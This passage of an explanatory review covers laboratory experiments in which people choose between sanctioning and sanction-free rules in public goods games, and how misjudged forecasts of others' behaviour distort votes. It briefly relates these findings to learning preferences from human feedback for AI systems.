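# Learning from human choices between rules: lessons from experiments on choosing sanctioning institutions

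## Background: cooperation games, sanctions and choices between rules

Experiments on institutional choice study how people who face a cooperation problem choose the rules that will then apply to them. An institution is the set of rules under which a group interacts, or "the rules of the game", as *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) puts it. People usually choose between a sanctioning institution, which lets the group punish low contributors, and a sanction-free one, which is the same game without punishments or rewards. The literature began to grow quickly around 2000, and *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews 38 studies. People's first choices often differ from their later ones. In the best-known experiment, from 2006, most players avoided the sanctioning institution at first, but nearly all had moved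 to it by the end. Researchers who want to infer which rules people prefer therefore have to decide which choices to treat as evidence of those preferences.

### The public goods game

The workhorse of these experiments is the linear public goods game. Each of $n$ players receives an endowment of $e$ tokens. Player $i$ puts $c_i$ of them into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by $r$ and splits it equally among all the players, whatever each of them put in. Player $i$ therefore earns

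$$e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < r < n.$$

The two limits on $r$ create the problem. A token put in the fund is worth more to the group than a token kept, because $r$ is above 1, but the player who gave it gets back less than a token, because $r$ is below $n$.

With four players, 20 tokens each and $r = 1.6$, each token in the fund pays 0.4 to every player. If all four contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each, while the fourth, the free rider, earns 44: the 20 tokens kept plus 24 from the fund. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing, and four such players earn 20 each instead of the 32 they could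 have had.

### Why contributions usually fall

Real players start out more generous than that. *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) puts the typical first-round contribution at about half the endowment and the average over ten rounds at around a quarter. Contributions jump back up when the experimenter announces a fresh start, so the decline is hard to explain only by players learning over a few rounds that free riding earns them more.

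A better explanation comes from Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, who used exactly the four-player game above with 140 students in Zurich. In one part of the experiment each student filled in a table: if the others give 0 on average, I give this much; if they give 1, this much; and so on up to 20. Real money depended on the entries. In the other part the same students played ten rounds with changing partners and said each time what they expected the others to give. By their tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23 percent were free riders who gave nothing whatever the others did. (Another 12 percent matched others up to a point and then gave less, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no pattern.)

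Contributions fell in all six sessions, mainly because people on average only partly matched each other's contributions. If everyone expects the others to give 10 and gives 8, everyone then sees 8, lowers their expectation partway towards it, and gives a little less than they now expect. After ten rounds of this, little cooperation is left. Free riders speed up the decline, but Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations show the same decline without them.

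Contributions decline on average, but some groups escape the decline. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions separated early onto a high path and a low one, and rarely converged afterwards. Groups in which about 60 percent of the players gave more than the norm in the early rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. So a person who turns down sanctions at the start may understand the game and be betting, sometimes correctly, that their group will keep cooperating without sanctions.

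### Making free riders pay

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what everyone contributed and can spend some of their own earnings to reduce somebody else's. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) made famous a version in which every punishment point takes away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points a player assigns to somebody cost one token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

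In the earlier example, the lone free rider earned 44 tokens. If each of the three contributors spends two tokens on two punishment points, the free rider loses 60% of the 44 tokens and ends with 17.6, well below the 32 that contributing would have earned. Each contributor drops from 24 to 22. The punishment destroys 32.4 tokens in total, leaving the group with 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Whether the punishment is worthwhile depends on what happens next. If the free rider contributes from then on and nobody has to punish again, the group earns 128 tokens a round instead of 116 and makes up the loss in three rounds.

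People punish others in these games, although under standard assumptions they shouldn't, and the option to punish should have no effect. Punishing costs money and brings nothing back in the last round, so selfish players won't do it then. The threat is therefore empty in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. In Fehr and Gächter's games without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing in the final round. With punishment, in groups whose membership stayed fixed, 82.5 percent gave their entire endowment in the final round.

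The effect of punishment on earnings is much less settled. The best current evidence comes from *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025). They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat, and ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants recruited online. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. They measured earnings, after subtracting the costs of punishing, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does. Punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave of games, run to check the first, the drop was smaller (0.72 to 0.68) and could just barely be due to chance.

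The effect of punishment varies widely around these averages. In one setting of the second wave, punishment cut the figure from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised it from 0.63 to 0.81. The best predictor of the direction of the effect was whether the players could communicate. Some players also punish high contributors, apparently often in retaliation. Someone who prefers to do without peer punishment could therefore easily be right about the particular game they are playing.

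A formal sanction replaces punishment by other players with an automatic fine. In the experiment by Markussen and colleagues, players were fined a fixed amount for every token they kept, and everyone paid a flat fee each round to run the scheme, whether or not anyone was fined. A token in the fund returns 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so without a fine, a player gains 0.6 by keeping it instead. A fine above 0.6 per token makes contributing the most profitable choice, and economists call such a fine deterrent. A fine below 0.6 is non-deterrent because free riding, though less profitable than before, still pays more than contributing.

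The table applies their two fines, 0.8 and 0.4 per token kept, to the four-player game, with a running fee of 2 tokens per player.

| Rule | Value to a player of a token kept | Value to a player of a token contributed | Each player's earnings if nobody contributes | Each player's earnings if all contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 20 | 32 |
| Non-deterrent fine (0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 30 |
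| Deterrent fine (0.8) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 30 |

Fines can also be lump sums. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) had groups of three play a single round in which anyone who gave less than the full 20 tokens lost a fixed amount. A player earned 10 tokens more by keeping everything than by giving everything, so a fine of 4 was non-deterrent and a fine of 14 was deterrent. When the experimenters imposed the rules, players gave 30 percent of their endowment with no fine, 38 percent with the small fine (a difference that could easily be due to chance) and 93 percent with the large one.

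### Chosen and imposed institutions

Those percentages come from imposed, or exogenous, institutions, which the experimenter assigns. A chosen, or endogenous, institution is one the players pick themselves, either by migration, where each person joins the group whose rules they prefer, or by ballot, where a vote binds the whole group.

The same rule can work differently when a group chooses it than when it is imposed. When Tyran and Feld let groups vote on the small fine, contributions reached 64 percent in the groups that accepted it, against 38 percent where the experimenters had imposed it. The large fine worked almost perfectly either way. Dannenberg and Gallier separate four effects that are mixed together in a comparison between groups with and without a chosen institution. First, the rule itself has an effect, as it does when imposed. Second, the people who opt for the rule may have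 been more cooperative to begin with. Third, players learn something about each other's intentions from the choice. Fourth, taking part in a decision may itself make people more willing to act for the group.

This makes it harder to forecast how well a rule will work, because results from groups that had the rule imposed on them may understate its effectiveness, while results from groups that chose it may overstate it.

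### Choosing a rule is not choosing an outcome

If someone offers you 30 tokens or 20, your answer tells them which you like better. A choice between rules is only indirectly a choice between outcomes. The economist James Buchanan, whose work Vanberg (2015) surveys in *Constitutional Political Economy*, explained this with poker. The players first agree on the rules of the game, and then each decides how to play a hand. They can vote for rules but not directly for a pattern of winnings, because the winnings also depend on how everybody plays.

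In the table above, a voter picks a row and the group's behaviour determines the column. Suppose a group in which nobody contributes and everyone earns 20 tokens votes on the deterrent fine. If the fine passed and nobody changed their behaviour, each player would lose 16 tokens in fines and 2 in fees, leaving 2. This loss of 18 is the direct effect of the rule, meaning its effect with behaviour held fixed. But the fine makes contributing profitable, and once everyone contributes, each player earns 30. The further gain of 28 is the indirect effect, which comes from the change in behaviour. Two voters who both want more tokens may therefore vote differently, one voting no because they consider only the direct effect and the other voting yes because they foresee both.

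*Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice* (Vanberg and Buchanan, 1989) divides a preference over rules into an interest component (what the person wants) and a theory component (how the person thinks the rules will work). A vote alone doesn't separate the two, and the theory component is wrong in a predictable direction. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which a majority voted against policies that hurt directly but would have left them better off overall, because they underestimated how much a new policy changes what other people do.

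More recent results suggest that this blind spot can greatly affect support for a reform. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) asked participants to vote between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would raise welfare. When the reform was a tax on the harmful behaviour, 27.5 percent supported it. Support was 41.7 percent when the reform added incentives meant to appeal even to voters with this blind spot, and 70 percent when it consisted entirely of such incentives. The 27.5 percent therefore does not measure how many people wanted what the reform would bring.

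Chatbot developers commonly collect preferences by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. The person may judge badly, for example by missing an error in the answer they prefer, but they can read both answers, and neither changes with what other users decide to do. To judge a rule, however, a person has to predict the behavior of people they may never have met, who are also making predictions about others.

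This matters when an AI system proposes the rules. A system that learns from votes, as one did when it designed redistribution rules for a game of this kind, will learn the voters' forecasting errors along with their wishes. It may also propose rules that no group has ever lived under, leaving voters with even less evidence for predicting how other people will behave.

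## What happened when people could move between institutions

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would put up with punishment if they could leave at any time.

### The 2006 experiment

Eighty-four people played 30 rounds in populations of 12 that stayed the same throughout. Each round went like this:

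1. All 12 players chose, privately and at the same moment, between a group with sanctions and a group without.
2. Each group played a public goods game among its own members, with 20 tokens per player and the fund multiplied by 1.6.
3. Each player received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw what every other member had contributed and could spend these tokens on one another. A token spent on punishment took three from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. Players in the sanction-free group just kept the 20.
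4. Everyone saw detailed results, without names, for every player in both groups. Then the next round began, and moving cost nothing.

If all members contribute everything and nobody punishes, each earns 52 tokens in either group. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. Players who cared only about money would therefore earn 40 in either group and have no reason to prefer one.

In the first round, 37 percent of players chose the sanctioning group. They contributed an average of 12.7 of their 20 tokens, compared with 7.3 in the sanction-free group. Nearly half of them contributed 15 tokens or more, and about three-quarters of these high contributors punished people who had given little. These punishers made up 13 percent of all players, and punishing cost them many tokens. Average earnings in the sanctioning group were 38.1 tokens, less than its members would have earned if none of them had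 contributed or punished. The sanction-free group averaged 44.4 tokens. Its free riders earned the most, at 49.7 tokens, while free riders in the sanctioning group earned 30.2.

At that point, players comparing the two groups had reason to avoid sanctions. But contributions in the sanction-free group collapsed, as they usually do, and from round five onwards a high contributor under sanctions earned more than a free rider without them. By round ten, members of the sanctioning group were contributing 90 percent of their tokens. In the last round, 93 percent of players were in the sanctioning group and contributed 97 percent of their tokens, up from 64 percent at the start. The few who remained in the sanction-free group contributed nothing.

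People changed their behaviour abruptly when they moved. Of those who switched to the sanctioning group, 80 percent raised their contribution at once, and 27 percent went from giving nothing in one round to giving everything in the next. Of those who moved the other way, 71 percent cut their contribution, and 17 percent went from giving everything to giving nothing. Many free riders, then, would contribute fully as soon as they were under a different rule.

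Players also punished less over time, because there was less to punish. Around 40 percent still contributed a lot and did some punishing during the last 20 rounds, but towards the end this cost them less than 2 percent of their earnings compared with high contributors who did not punish. Rewards seem to have had little effect. Players tended to contribute more in the round after being punished but, if anything, slightly less after being rewarded.

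### Why people moved

Perhaps players simply copied whoever was earning most, which fits the timing in the 2006 experiment rather well. The top earners in round one were free riders in the sanction-free group, and there were more of them in round two. Once high contributors in the sanctioning group began to earn more than the free riders, players moved to that group.

Higher earnings explain people's moves less well in *Voting with Feet* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach 2009), a follow-up experiment with 96 people that allowed punishment but not rewards. Over the first 15 rounds, average earnings in the punishment group were no higher than in the other group. By Gürerk's count, almost 40 percent of the moves into the punishment group in those rounds came when it had just earned less than the other group. The prospect of later profits doesn't explain these moves either, because a patient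 player could have waited to join until others had finished disciplining the free riders.

Averages can mislead here, though. Among newcomers who contributed a lot, earnings rose from 40.1 to 49.1 tokens for those who did not punish and fell from 40.4 to 35.4 for those who did. Since players could see individual results from both groups, an attentive one could have noticed that contributing a lot without punishing was profitable, even while the group's average earnings made joining look like a bad deal. Some of that 40 percent may therefore have been motivated by money.

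Conformity is the claim that newcomers do what the members around them do, even against their own interests. High contributions can't test this, because the threat of punishment makes contributing profitable anyway. Punishing others is a better test because it costs money and players had no way to single out those who didn't punish. In the 2006 experiment, 63 percent of players always punished immediately after moving to the sanctioning group, which the three economists took as strong evidence of conformity. In the punishment-only experiment, about two-thirds of newcomers did not punish in the round they arrived. The two figures count slightly different things (players in the first, arrivals in the second), but the second is hard to reconcile with a strong, immediate tendency to conform. It is still plausible that newcomers conform more slowly, since 82 percent of members who were ever in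 the group with someone contributing less than they did punished such a person at least once.

The remaining explanation is that cooperative people were looking for each other. The gap between 12.7 and 7.3 tokens in round one suggests this, but the threat of punishment could also have caused it. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2018) separated the two explanations by having everybody play five rounds without punishment before anyone could choose a group. Those who contributed more in these rounds were more likely to enter a group with punishment at the first opportunity. So were people who shared more money with a stranger in a separate online test.

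This sorting seems to matter a lot to how well the group works. When Gürerk and colleagues assigned new players to the two groups, following the same pattern of moves as the earlier players, contributions under punishment averaged 11.0 tokens instead of 18.7. In the journal version, *On cooperation in open communities*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2014) credit free movement with matching the right people at the start. But it isn't enough for cooperators to find each other. In 1999 Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let players move between groups with identical rules and no punishment. Free riders followed the cooperators from group to group, and contributions declined.

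There is also a formal model of why anybody would pay to punish, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It assumes that people dislike unequal earnings. Player $i$, who earns $x_i$ in a group of $n$, has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0),$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player minds being behind others and $\beta_i$ how much the player minds being ahead. A contributor with a high $\alpha_i$ may gladly spend one token to take three from a free rider, because this narrows the gap between them. Working through the model for their own game, Gürerk and colleagues found that cooperation in the punishment group can survive at most two members who care only about money, however large the group is. The early punishment groups, with about four members, came fairly close to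 meeting that condition.

Under the model, the later groups, which had 10 to 12 members, had less than a 1 percent chance of sustaining cooperation. Yet in the last round, 87 of the 88 people in the punishment groups contributed all 20 tokens, and the other contributed 19. Far more people punished than the model allows for. A reasonable interpretation is that a few cooperative players moved to the sanctioning group first and paid to punish free riders, and others joined later because they could earn more there.

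### Punishment without rewards, and rewards without punishment

Removing rewards made almost no difference to which institution people chose. In the punishment-only experiment, 31 percent chose the institution with punishment at first and 92 percent chose it at the end.

The results were very different without punishment. Gürerk describes a version with 72 players in which the alternative to the sanction-free group allowed only rewards, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient three. This time 76 percent chose the reward group immediately, and the share hardly changed over 30 rounds. Contributions in that group fell from 55 percent of the endowment in the first five rounds to 35 percent in the last five. The share of players who rewarded people contributing at least as much as themselves also fell, from 79 to 30 percent.

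Gürerk concludes that rewards perform poorly. In the second half of the game, players achieved 18 percent of the possible gains in the version with rewards and 67 percent in the version with punishment. This comparison is a bit unfair to rewards because they create money, so the most a player could earn per round was 92 tokens, against 52 in the punishment version. In tokens, players earned about 49 per round when rewards were available and about 48 when punishment was available. Rewards did fail to keep contributions up, but the people who liked them at the start and continued to like them lost no money as a result.

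In *When to Leave the Carrots for the Sticks*, Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2017) had seven populations of 12 people choose between the two institutions, again for 30 rounds. The share of players in the punishment group was 16 percent during the first three rounds and fell to 7 percent by rounds 10 to 12. It then rose to 39 percent over the last three rounds and was still climbing when the experiment ended.

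The players who started the move to punishment groups were mostly the best contributors. Chugunova and colleagues found 21 cases in which a player moved into an empty or nearly empty punishment group and stayed for more than one round. In 14 of them the player had just contributed everything, and in three the player had contributed nothing. Going unrewarded made full contributors about 8 percentage points more likely to leave their group in the next round. In the punishment group, they rarely had to punish anyone. By rounds 16 to 18, every member was contributing all 20 tokens and nobody spent anything on punishment.

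Average earnings over the whole game were higher in the reward group than in the punishment group (54 tokens against 45), and Chugunova and colleagues conclude that the movers gave up profit for the sake of a more equal group. But the movers were not average members of the reward group. In a reward group with an average contribution of 10 tokens, a full contributor who receives no rewards gets 16 tokens from the fund and keeps 20 from the reward stage, ending the round with 36. In a punishment group where everybody contributes fully and nobody punishes, the same player earns 52, and even alone in that group the player would earn 40. For the people most likely to move, the fairer group was also the more profitable one, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how they would trade fairness against money.

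### When players can't see clearly who contributed

In all of these games, players knew exactly what everybody had contributed, which is rare in real life. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) varied how accurate this information was. In one version, players saw each other's true contributions. In another, each displayed contribution had a 90 percent chance of being right, and in a third, only a 50 percent chance. Wrong displays showed some other amount picked at random, so with 90 percent accuracy, one time in ten a person who gave everything appeared to have given less.

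In each population, ten players chose among three groups: no punishment, peer punishment, and central punishment. In the central punishment group, a single "authority" decided on all punishments, and the members shared the cost. The experimenters picked the authority by lot and paid that person more when the members contributed more. The game lasted 32 rounds, and players could switch groups every fourth round.

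At the start roughly two-thirds or more avoided punishment in all three versions. After that the versions diverged. Over the whole game, peer punishment was the most popular choice when information was perfect, the three groups drew similar numbers at 90 percent accuracy, and the punishment-free group came out ahead at 50 percent. Staying out of punishment at 50 percent accuracy was quite sensible. Players earned 25.4 tokens per round there, against 25.9 under peer punishment and 25.7 under an authority, so there was next to nothing to gain by moving. (By the last four rounds the three shares in that version were close enough that chance could explain the differences.)

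Punishing people who had contributed at least the group average drove players from one kind of punishment to the other. Punishing free riders had no clear effect on that choice. This helps explain why some authorities attracted many players. Nicklisch and colleagues compared how often each authority and the peer punishers in the same population punished people who appeared to have contributed more than average. When information about contributions was imperfect, authorities who did this less often than the peers ended up with the largest of the three groups. When the information was perfect, even such authorities ended up with fewer players than peer punishment.

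In this game, whether people want a central authority depends on how good the information is and on who happens to become the authority.

### A rule that almost nobody picked

Fehr and Williams offered the longest menu. After the five opening rounds, their 128 players, most of them students in Zurich, spent 20 rounds moving among four groups:

- no punishment
- ordinary peer punishment
- peer punishment with an extra stage, in which members first answered privately how much each person should contribute, and everyone then saw the average answer
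- punishment by a judge, whom the members elected anew each round, with the same extra stage

The answers in the extra stage were not binding. Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger had earlier found that such statements don't increase cooperation when players can't punish.

Almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment, which much of this literature studies, in any round. The punishment-free group began with 37 percent of the players and soon emptied. By the second round, about three-quarters of the players were in the two groups with the extra stage. A few rounds later nearly everyone was, with roughly 55 percent in the group with a judge and 45 percent in the group that combined peer punishment with the extra stage. Members of both groups contributed about 90 percent of their tokens right away, without the long and expensive period of discipline seen in 2006.

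Fehr and Williams write that their subjects universally rejected ordinary peer punishment, but this result depended on the other options. In a control experiment, they removed the extra stage everywhere, which left three groups to choose from: no punishment, peer punishment and an elected judge. In the last five rounds, about 30 percent of players were in the peer punishment group, compared with almost none when they could also choose peer punishment with the extra stage. When hardly anybody picks a rule, it may only be because a very similar and slightly better one was available.

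The final split of 55 to 45 doesn't describe a typical population. In four of the eleven populations everybody ended up under a judge, and in six others at least two-thirds chose peer punishment. After the first few rounds, usually no more than one person moved per round. Both institutions worked about equally well by then, so anyone who left the bigger group would have gained little and had fewer people to cooperate with. The final split therefore partly reflects which group became established first.

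### Two counts, two recommendations

The table compares early and late choices for the two-way menus.

| Choice on offer | Share counted | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment and rewards, or neither (Gürerk, the 2006 experiment) | Punishment and rewards | 37% | 93% |
| Punishment or nothing (Gürerk and colleagues) | Punishment | 31% | 92% |
| Punishment or nothing (Chugunova and colleagues, average of three rounds) | Punishment | 38% | 85% |
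| Rewards or nothing (Gürerk) | Rewards | 76% | 88% |
| Punishment or rewards (Chugunova and colleagues, average of three rounds) | Punishment | 16% | 39% |

People also moved towards sanctions when the penalty was automatic. Dannenberg and Gallier describe two experiments by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel in which people could move between a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player version of the same problem) and a copy with lower payoffs for not cooperating. In the second half, almost everyone was playing the modified game when the reduction was large enough to make cooperating the better choice, and about two-thirds were when it was too small to do that.

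A committee that went by the first count in any of the top three rows would recommend doing without sanctions, but if it went by the last count, it would recommend sanctions by a huge majority, even though the people and the game were the same.

Players know more by the last round than they did in the first, and Gürerk found that simply telling newcomers how earlier groups had fared made them less reluctant to join the punishment group. But the options have also changed, so the last count is not just a better-informed answer to the same question. In round one, players don't yet know how either group will turn out. In round 30, they choose between a sanctioning group in which everybody contributes and a sanction-free group with hardly anyone in it, where nobody contributes. A player who would prefer to keep the same eleven cooperative companions without sanctions cannot choose that. The 93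 percent who chose the sanctioning group therefore preferred cooperation with sanctions to no cooperation without them, but this doesn't show that they liked sanctions.

The result in the last round depends on when the experimenters stopped. If Chugunova and colleagues had stopped after round 12, they would have reported an overwhelming and stable preference for rewards.

The number of people who choose a rule at first is the better guide to whether people will sign up for it, and the number under it in later rounds is the better guide to whether they will stay once it is running. Either number is hard to interpret without knowing the round, what members of each group were contributing and earning at the time, which other rules were available, and whether people were still switching between groups.

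## Deciding what a choice shows: values or beliefs about other people

In the first round of the 2006 experiment, 63 percent of players stayed out of the sanctioning group. Some of them may have disliked punishment. Others may have had nothing against it but doubted that it would get anyone to contribute. A designer who only counts choices can't tell which players need a different rule because they dislike punishment and which need better information because they doubt that it works.

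### The standard model of choice

Economists often model a choice between two rules with a logistic function. If a person expects utility $EU_A$ from rule A and $EU_B$ from rule B, the probability that they choose B is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (EU_B - EU_A)}}.$$

The probability of choosing B is 50 percent when the two rules look equally good, and it rises as B looks better. The number $\lambda$ sets how closely choices follow utility. At $\lambda = 0$ people choose at random, and at $\lambda = 1$ someone who expects 2 more units of utility from B chooses it 88 percent of the time.

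Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, which they call the Boltzmann distribution, when they train systems on human comparisons. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes it as one of the most common ways to model noisy feedback, and warns that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong.

The trouble for anyone studying rules lies inside $EU$. The expected utility of a rule $R$ is

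$$EU_R = \sum_s p_R(s)\, u_R(s),$$

where $s$ is something the other people might do, $p_R(s)$ is how likely the person thinks it is under that rule, and $u_R(s)$ is how much they would value the result. Suppose two people would get nothing from rule B if the others free ride. One values a cooperative group under B at 10 and gives it a 50 percent chance. The other values it at only 5 but is certain of it. Both have an expected utility of 5, so the model predicts the same choices from them. Collecting more votes gives a better estimate of the 5, but never reveals which person cast them.

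In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) pointed out that in economic data generally, many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same observed choices. Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct and attributing whatever the payoffs don't explain to preferences. In AI, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argued against a similar shortcut, treating what a person chooses most often as what they value most. Its experiments found that people don't reason this way when they infer what someone else wants.

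### A tax that makes cooperation pay

To test whether wrong expectations change votes, Dal Bó and colleagues needed two rules, one clearly better for the voters than the other. They used a prisoner's dilemma and the same game with a tax. The table shows a player's points in each game.

| Your choice | The other player's choice | Your points without the tax | Your points with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
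| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

Every player starts with 5 points. Cooperating costs a player $c = 2$ and gives the other player $b = 6$, so without the tax a player always earns 2 more by defecting. The tax takes $t_C = 1$ from anyone who cooperates and $t_D = 4$ from anyone who defects. The tax lowers every payoff, but cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Dal Bó and colleagues call the taxed version the Harmony Game. Two players who care only about points should earn 5 each without the tax and 8 each with it.

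This gain of 3 points has three parts. The direct effect of the tax is that each player would lose 4 points if both kept defecting. The two indirect effects come from switching to cooperation. A player gets 1 point back by switching and gains another 6 when the other player switches, so almost all of the benefit depends on the other player.

How much change does a voter have to expect before the tax looks worthwhile? Take someone who cares only about their own points and knows that they will defect without the tax and cooperate with it. Let $q_0$ be the chance, in their view, that the other player cooperates without the tax, and $q_1$ the chance with it. Leaving out the 5 starting points, they expect $b q_0$ without the tax and $b q_1 - c - t_C$ with it. They favour the tax if

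$$q_1 - q_0 > \frac{c + t_C}{b} = \frac{2 + 1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose a voter expects 30 percent of players to cooperate without the tax, which is worth 1.8 points to them. If they expect 60 percent to cooperate with the tax, they expect 0.6 points under it and vote against it. If they have the same values but expect 95 percent to cooperate with the tax, they expect 2.7 points and vote in favour.

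The tax on defectors, $t_D$, doesn't appear in this condition because the voter never expects to pay it. It has to exceed $c + t_C$ for cooperating to earn more than defecting, but raising it further wins no votes from people like this. It can even lose votes from people who expect to keep defecting because they don't realise that their own behaviour will change. They will want the tax only if they expect cooperation to rise by more than $t_D / b$, or two-thirds.

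### How people voted

Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 768 students at Berkeley and Brown. The students played one of the games for five rounds in groups of six, with a new partner each round. They then joined new groups, and each group played one of the two games for five more rounds. In some groups the majority chose the game, and in others one randomly picked member's choice applied to everyone. In the control groups the computer picked the game at random, to show how people behave in each game when nobody has chosen it.

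In control groups that started without the tax, 16 percent of choices were cooperative without it and 92 percent with it. This gap of 76 percentage points is well above the 50 needed to make the tax worthwhile. Even so, 53.6 percent of voters rejected the tax. The share rejecting it was 53 percent when a random member decided and 61 percent in a single majority vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

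After voting, but before hearing the result, most of these students estimated how likely a player in a similar session was to cooperate in each game, and earned money for accuracy. Those who had started without the tax expected it to raise cooperation by 35 points on average, less than half the actual increase. They expected too little cooperation with the tax and too much without it, even though they had just played five rounds without the tax and seen most people defect. Students who voted against the tax expected a rise of only about 20 points.

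This doesn't show that the expectations caused the votes. Someone might reject a tax on principle and then give an estimate that makes the vote look sensible. So Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students, who played the second half against a computer that copied the cooperation rates of earlier groups. A randomly chosen half of the students saw real figures from earlier groups in which 50 percent had cooperated both with and without the tax. The other half saw real figures from groups in which 17 percent had cooperated without the tax and 83 percent with it.

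Among students who saw no difference between the games, 76 percent voted against the tax, compared with just under 42 percent of those who saw the large difference. Concern for other people can't explain these votes, because the votes didn't affect anyone else's earnings. The experimenters also had the students defect without the tax and cooperate with it, so the information could hardly have worked by changing how they planned to play. The information moved the average expected rise in cooperation only from 20 to 36 points, which suggests that many voters were close to switching.

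Perhaps people just prefer the rule they already have. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues had 120 students start in the Harmony Game and then choose. Half of them voted to leave it, although nearly everyone had been cooperating. (The instructions for these students spoke of a subsidy, so the word "tax" wasn't the reason.)

Most of the disadvantage of leaving appeared only after the first round. In the first round after the change, 58 percent of players in the groups that left still cooperated, and players in those groups earned an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.6 for those who stayed. Over all five rounds, cooperation in the groups that left averaged 36 percent, and their players earned an average of 6.4 points, compared with 7.7 for those who stayed.

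In another version, 120 students voted again before every round. Opposition to the tax fell from 51 percent in the first vote to 28 percent in the fifth. Of the 34 students who still opposed it then, 25 had already played under the tax, and 18 of those 25 had seen cooperation rates with and without it differ by more than 50 percentage points. These 18 had enough evidence to judge the tax's effect, but they may not have trusted that evidence, or they may have cared about something besides earning points. In this version, Dal Bó and colleagues didn't ask students what they expected, because the question might have influenced later votes, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

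### Mistaking an error for a dislike

A designer might see only the votes, which split fairly evenly, and assume that voters know how others will behave. With the true gap of 76 percentage points, the tax is worth $6 \times 0.76 - 3 = 1.56$ points a round to the self-interested voter above. But in the logistic model, people split evenly only when both options have the same utility. The designer therefore has to conclude that voters dislike the tax itself, by about 1.6 points a round.

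Voters actually expected a rise of 35 percentage points, which makes the tax worth $6 \times 0.35 - 3 = -0.9$ points, so they thought it would cost them money. If about half of them voted for it anyway, they must on average have liked it slightly. Dal Bó and colleagues fitted a more careful logistic model to 408 votes, allowing for people who don't foresee changes in their own behaviour, and similarly found that voters split evenly only when the untaxed game looked about 0.8 points better. People report their expectations imprecisely, so the 0.8 may not reflect a real liking for the tax, but there is no sign of the dislike that the designer inferred.

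A designer who believes people dislike taxes will look for a rule without them or give up, while one who knows that people wrongly forecast what others will do can try to correct the forecasts, or change the rule so that its appeal depends less on them.

Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have run into a related problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities affect which behaviour they say they prefer, and that training on these preferences can produce a worse agent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes evaluators who watched a video of a simulated hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper proposes applying the feedback to what the evaluator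 believed had happened.

The same idea works for votes. Someone who expects the tax to raise cooperation by 20 points has, in effect, voted on a tax that does only that. They would lose 1.8 points a round under such a tax, so they were right to reject it. A system that learned from the vote in this way wouldn't learn how they feel about a tax that raises cooperation by 76 points, but it would avoid learning something false. It would need a good estimate of what each voter expected, though, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that nobody can model such beliefs precisely.

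### When rejecting the tax is correct

The designer shouldn't assume that every vote against the tax is a mistake, either. In *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025) had 701 people in Britain choose between the same two games twice, once against an opponent they knew had solved 3 of 18 puzzles in a reasoning test and once against an opponent they knew had solved 15.

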